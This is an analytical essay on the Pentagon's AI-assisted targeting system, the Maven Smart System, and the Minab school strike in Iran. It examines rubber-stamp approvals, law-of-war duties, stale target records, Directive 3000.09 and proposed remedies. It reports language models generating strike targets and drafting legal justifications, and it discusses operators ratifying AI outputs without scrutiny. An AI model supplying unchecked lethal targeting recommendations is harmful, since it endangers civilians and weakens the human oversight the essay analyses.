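The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike has been almost finished for months, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some staff it wouldn't come out until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there were "no updates to announce at this time". More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth again on October 8. The Pentagon had apparently still not published the report by early December.

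Congress may use the annual defense bill to make the Pentagon share the final report of its investigation. The bill was still in final negotiations on December 2, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days start only when the Pentagon decides the investigation is complete.

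## Is approval by click a real human decision?

A click can record a real decision, just as a signature can. Critics of MSS allege click-through approval, in which a person confirms a machine's proposal without truly examining it. To judge whether the colonel does this when she approves the attack on the launcher beside the farm, we need to know whether she could have refused, and whether she would have refused if the supposed launcher had been a cement mixer.

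A person who approves a target in MSS almost certainly could have dismissed it instead. Nothing in the public record suggests that the system forces anyone to approve a target, and Army leaders count dismissing one as a decision. It is much harder to establish that the person would have caught a bad target. Officials and critics often argue about different questions, because officials insist that people can refuse, while critics doubt that people under pressure do.

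### The case for the system

Defenders such as Colonel Cukor and Cameron Stanley point out that much of the work MSS replaced was gathering data and moving it between systems. Copying a coordinate from one terminal to another takes no judgment, so a click that does the copying removes drudgery and typing errors. The click may also leave a better record than a whiteboard.

Admiral Cooper and Palantir have both publicly promised that people make the targeting decisions. After the strike on the school in Minab, the former military officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed people rather than AI. Blaming people helps Palantir more than it helps the military, because people were supposed to be the safeguard.

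Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told CNBC in June 2026 that Maven lets America fight with "great precision" and at very low cost "to us in terms of lives and casualties", according to Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War*. His claim about casualties does not cover the people who live near the targets.

These replies vary a lot in how much evidence supports them.

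| Reply | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People choose and approve the targets | Good: Stanley's demonstration and Probasco's study both describe people making the formal choices |
| Clicks replace retyping, not thought | Fairly good on the retyping: officials, CSIS and Probasco describe the old process in similar terms, but nobody has published timings for each step |
| Records improve | Plausible: Manson reports that MSS tags every piece of data, but the public hasn't seen an investigation use those tags |
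| Judgment doesn't suffer | Weak: CSIS asserts this without a measurement |
| Strikes are more precise | Weak: Karp offered no figures in the reported remarks |

### What the law requires of the person who approves

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets no minimum time for a decision. The most relevant rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

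The approver must also refuse an attack if she expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian, she must call off the attack.

The colonel doesn't have to study the imagery herself. She can rely on an analyst and a lawyer if she has good reason to trust their work, and her legal responsibility depends on the information she had or should have had. An approval that takes ten seconds can therefore be lawful if other people checked the launcher properly. Taking ten minutes doesn't guarantee that it is lawful, because everyone may have carefully read the same stale record.

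The protocol also requires an attacker to presume, if it is unclear whether a school or a house is serving a military purpose, that it isn't. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its manual in 2023. These presumptions protect civilians only if the person who decides knows about the doubt, so a note left in a separate database is a legal problem as well as a practical one.

*Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026), from the Asser Institute, a Dutch center for international law, applies these rules to Minab. Bo explains that a failure to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. She thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff hadn't at least accepted the risk. That goes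 further than the public evidence, because a planner whose file described a naval facility, and who never saw the analysts' doubts, may have been careless without knowingly risking children's lives.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that the legal standard itself could weaken. That standard is what a reasonable commander would have done. If approving targets at great speed becomes normal, a hasty check may start to look reasonable.

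One way to judge a quick approval is by the reason for the hurry. The colonel has little time to check a launcher that could leave within the hour. But the school at Minab had stood in the same place for years, and the hurry came from the plan for the opening assault. An army that sets its own deadline for attacking a building shouldn't be able to use that deadline to excuse not checking it. Planners could fairly reply that hitting everything at once protects their own troops, but that doesn't explain why nobody had corrected the file in the preceding years.

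### Is there too little time for each target?

Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours in the early phase of recent operations, an average of one every 69 seconds. They argue that AI shortens the time for each decision and increases the number of decisions, until legally required checks become impractical.

The gap between strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, though, because many people work at once and staff may have prepared a file years earlier. Defenders of MSS can also argue that it saves clerical time, which staff could then spend on judgment.

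Whether they do depends on how many more targets they take on. Suppose that one person used to spend an hour on each target, with 45 minutes for moving data around and 15 for judging it, and that MSS cuts the 45 minutes to five. (These numbers are made up.)

| Targets per person per hour | Minutes per target | Minutes left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 |
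| 10 | 6 | 1 |

In this example, the person could handle three times as many targets without losing any time for judgment, but ten times as many would leave almost no time for it. It is therefore hard to believe both that judgment doesn't suffer under MSS and that output rises tenfold, unless the military also adds people or the old process wasted much of its judging time.

The critics' evidence is strongest for the first day of the war with Iran, when the demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalize targets. The officials who described this to Bloomberg blamed the demand rather than the software, but MSS made it possible to meet that demand. There is much less evidence about the later weeks.

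### Does the screen make a weak case look finished?

By the time the launcher reaches the colonel, its entry may contain a label, a map symbol, a high priority, a recommended rocket battery and a time to impact. Most of this follows from the label and is not separate evidence that the object is a launcher. Once a person or a model labeled the object a launcher, it got a launcher's symbol, matched the commander's list of priorities and received the weapon listed for launchers in the staff's table. These details will therefore agree with one another even if the label is wrong.

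Woodcock and Dorsey call the wider problem "cognitive outsourcing". Smart-looking interfaces and fluent language encourage people to accept what they read, and operators end up "ratifying outputs rather than independently interrogating underlying intelligence". They also argue that friction gives people room to verify and doubt, so it shouldn't be seen as inefficiency.

People who defend friction in target approval are right about some kinds, such as passing the file to a lawyer, but retyping a coordinate is hardly worth keeping. The military should therefore find out which of the old handovers caught mistakes, which no public study has done.

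Defenders can also reply that the old process may have hidden more. A commander who approved targets from PowerPoint slides probably saw one picture and a title, and couldn't click through to anything else. The experiments on trust in AI partly support this reply, because people resisted bad advice much better when they could check it. But the colonel needs time to open the other evidence and a reason to do so.

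One such reason would be a warning that a record is old. Bo writes that targeting platforms of this kind can flag the age of data and prompt users to verify it again, but she gives no source. It's not clear that MSS had a working function like this in February, though some of Central Command's staff expected one. Bo argues that if the military failed to set up such functions properly, that failure would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. If the warning existed and someone turned it off, that person bears serious responsibility.

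Woodcock and Dorsey also refer to reports that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of the 5,000 early targets. Other accounts give Grok a far smaller role, and most name Claude. If the figure is right, it strengthens Woodcock and Dorsey's case a good deal, because a language model's reasons are harder to verify than a box drawn around a vehicle.

### Does responsibility spread until nobody holds it?

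Suppose the rockets hit a cement mixer and kill its driver. The analyst could truthfully say that he only confirmed a label, and the lawyer could truthfully say that the attack was lawful on the facts in the file. The colonel could truthfully say that she relied on both of them, and Palantir that it doesn't supply the data.

Minab suggests that this is a realistic worry. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required the agency to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, but that some records had gone much longer without review. He also said that the agency had fully prepared only a small share of its hundreds of thousands of possible targets in Iran, and that his superiors found the state of the database acceptable. This is one man's testimony, and the Pentagon hasn't published anything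 to confirm or refute it. If he is right, the people who approved the strikes weren't the ones who knew that the records were stale.

Someone is still legally responsible. One commander holds engagement authority, and a state is responsible for the actions of its armed forces, whichever officer made the mistake. The United Nations mission could therefore reach a finding about the United States without identifying who approved the strike. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that AI complicates the attribution of responsibility but does not eliminate it.

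Nine months after the strike on the school, the public still doesn't know which level of command authorized it. The delay in publishing the internal investigation seems to have more to do with Hegseth's office than with MSS, whose records may well have made the investigation easier.

Palantir's general answer is better logs. In a February 2026 shareholder letter, Karp argued that detailed access permissions and "functional audit logs" can constrain what a government does, according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*. He was writing about surveillance and privacy, but the same functions would be useful for reviewing target approvals. If a log showed that the colonel opened the launcher's file at 10:24:10 and approved the attack at 10:24:19, we would know that she spent nine seconds on it, but not what her staff had told her beforehand.

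Logs make it much easier to trace an old database record than a language model's suggestion. Bo points to the "black box" problem, the difficulty of reconstructing why an AI system produced a particular output. This problem may matter little for Minab, because the reported error was a wrong description that people wrote down and others could have read. It would matter far more if staff had approved a target because a model recommended it.

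### Does easier nomination lead to more strikes?

When a step takes less effort, people usually do it more often. More strikes will kill more civilians even if the share of mistakes stays the same.

However, the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and a political decision to use them. When weapons are the limit, faster nomination could make attacks more selective. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, a staff that can prepare only 340 targets a day has to accept nearly all of them to keep every crew busy, while a staff that can prepare 1,000 can drop the 660 most doubtful. But as far as is publicly known, MSS ranks targets by the commander's priorities, so the staff might drop the 660 least important and keep some very doubtful ones.

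We can't say how many targets the United States would have struck without MSS. Officials described hours of preparation shrinking to minutes, so the software probably made the first day's target list longer. Nobody has shown that it led to more strikes over the whole campaign.

Karp told investors on a call in November 2026 that "our products are built to avoid war", because adversaries know how much pain they would suffer, according to Banner and Backbone. That may be true of an enemy thinking about attacking the United States, but it doesn't apply to wars that the United States starts, such as the Iran war. His claim about precision would be better tested by comparing civilian deaths per strike in wars fought with and without MSS, but no such comparison is public.

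### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it last reissued in January 2023. The directive requires the military to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define that phrase. In 2018 the US government told United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that "appropriate" was a flexible term, since the right level could vary with the weapon and the situation.

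The directive is mostly about what the design and training allow. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, officials must show that the screens, procedures and training let people exercise judgment, but this doesn't ensure that people will exercise it. People who authorize or operate the weapons must also use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, so it still matters what they actually checked.

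Terms such as "human in the loop" don't settle much either. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the phrase roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, in which an operator selects the targets. "Human on the loop" is closest to a weapon that selects its own targets while an operator supervises and can step in. An MSS user who approves each target is in the loop whether she spends ten minutes or nine seconds on it.

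### Does the directive cover software that only recommends?

The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, and MSS doesn't fire anything. On a narrow reading, that is the end of the matter.

The directive can also be read more broadly. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank the selected ones, as long as the operator still decides which to attack. MSS does something close to this. The directive's definition of "weapon system" comes from the Pentagon's dictionary and roughly covers weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need. A rocket battery that takes its targets from MSS might therefore count as one system with it.

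Under the broad reading, the military would have to test MSS in realistic conditions, train and certify its operators, and watch for environmental changes, such as snow, that call for new tests. Relevant staff would need to be able to understand and audit the data sources. But MSS wouldn't need the special approval from senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons, because semi-autonomous ones are exempt. It isn't publicly clear which reading the Pentagon applies to MSS.

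The definitions let an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general type of target doesn't count as one. Suppose the colonel approves "any launcher in this valley", and the software then sends each new launcher to a rocket battery without asking anyone. No operator has selected those launchers. If the directive applies at all, the combination of software and battery looks like an autonomous weapon system and would probably need the senior review.

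The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to its AI more generally. They require staff to use appropriate judgment and care, and they call for auditable data sources. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional watchdog, published a survey of ten officials who worked on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. KJZZ doesn't report whether MSS was among the ten.

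### What changed in 2026

On June 5 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

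The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version of the directive.

One paragraph of the memorandum makes commanders at every level accountable for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. A separate paragraph requires AI to be reliable and controllable and to operate within the law, which would include the law of war. Neither paragraph specifies what someone must check before approving an attack.

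A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) asked about both weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and about which civilian-harm staff were working on the risks of such software. He requested answers by June 26. His letter suggests that he wants the rules to cover this software too.

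### Comparing the remedies

Minab is a useful test of the proposed remedies, but they address different failures. A remedy that wouldn't have saved the school there might still catch a mislabeled cement mixer.

| Remedy | Would it have helped at Minab? | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Show a record's age and source | Probably, if the date was when someone last checked the building's use | The office that runs MSS |
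| Make approvers record their reasons | Perhaps, though it would mostly help investigators afterwards | Any commander |
| Audit how often reviewers reject targets | Only by exposing weak checking before the war | The Pentagon or its inspector general |
| Staff civilian-harm checks | Quite possibly, but officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts | The defense secretary |
| Pass a law on human judgment | Only if it had led the Pentagon to make one of the changes above | Congress |

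**Age and source.** The date should appear prominently on the colonel's approval screen. But if the former analyst's account is right, a great many records on Iran were out of date, and people who see a warning on nearly every file learn to click past it. For buildings, it would work better if MSS blocked a prepared target from moving forward until someone had compared a recent picture with the file. This would delay some attacks, but an attack on a building can usually wait a day. A moving launcher would need a different rule, because its label may be wrong even if it is only minutes old.

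A written reason helps investigators, and it also protects an honest commander, since the law judges her on what she knew at the time. A reason like "confirmed launcher" would be useless. It would be better to ask her which evidence she looked at and what might make the target civilian. The software must not write the answer for her. Air Force Times reported that a language model already drafts legal justifications for strikes. If that is true, a well-written reason in the file is no evidence that a person did the reasoning. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, which would make the record hard to alter later but wouldn't improve the reasons in it.

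**Rejection rates.** A low rejection rate could mean that the nominations are excellent or that reviewers aren't checking them, so auditors would also have to recheck some of the approvals. Suppose reviewers rejected 20 of 1,000 nominations, and an independent team with plenty of time re-examined 200 of the 980 they approved. If the team found ten that should have been rejected, there were probably about 49 among all 980. The reviewers would have caught 20 of 69 bad targets, or 29 percent, even if all their rejections were right. The military could run this check on its existing records from Iran. The result would be better evidence of whether approval is a real decision than official assurances are.

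Rebuilding the civilian-harm staff is the least technical remedy and probably the one I'd fund first. If a specialist needs half an hour for each target, a list of 1,000 would take 500 hours. That is five ten-hour days for the team of ten that Central Command used to have, and 50 days for the one person left after the cuts. A full team could have reviewed a prepared list in the weeks before an attack, but it couldn't keep up with 1,000 new targets in a day, so dynamic targets would still need quicker checks. AI oversight is also understaffed. The Pentagon authorized ten positions for its responsible-AI division in 2023, but only three were filled as of February 2026, according to KJZZ.

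### Palantir's November pitch and the bills in Congress

Palantir now emphasizes the protection of civilians. Two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this emphasis to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. In his letter to shareholders that month, Karp called Palantir's employees "the pioneers of a genuine and viable antiwar movement".

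The timing doesn't make Palantir insincere, and its new software for rechecking targets is a concrete improvement. If the Pentagon allowed it, the company could support its pitch by publishing how many targets the software has disqualified and how many bad ones it missed. It could also accept a contractual duty to flag stale records, the kind of responsibility it disclaimed after Minab.

The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The provision could close the gap in Directive 3000.09 because it covers planning, whether or not MSS is a weapon system. But the draft doesn't define that judgment, so the Pentagon could probably argue that a person clicking "approve" already satisfies the requirement.

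The committee's text also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make it harder to blame the software, but someone can be responsible for a decision she barely made. Another provision would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The Minab strike probably wouldn't qualify, since people approved the target and the missiles flew to preset coordinates.

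A stronger bill would specify what the approver must see, such as the date of the last check and any recorded objection, and would require the Pentagon to report how often reviewers reject targets. Neither NOTUS nor the Arms Control Association describes provisions like these in the Senate draft.

The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to Banner and Backbone. The Senate's version never reached a floor vote because an attempt to limit debate on taking it up failed in July. Negotiators were still working on a final text in early December, and one analyst expects the bill to slip into early 2027, after the new Democratic majorities take their seats.
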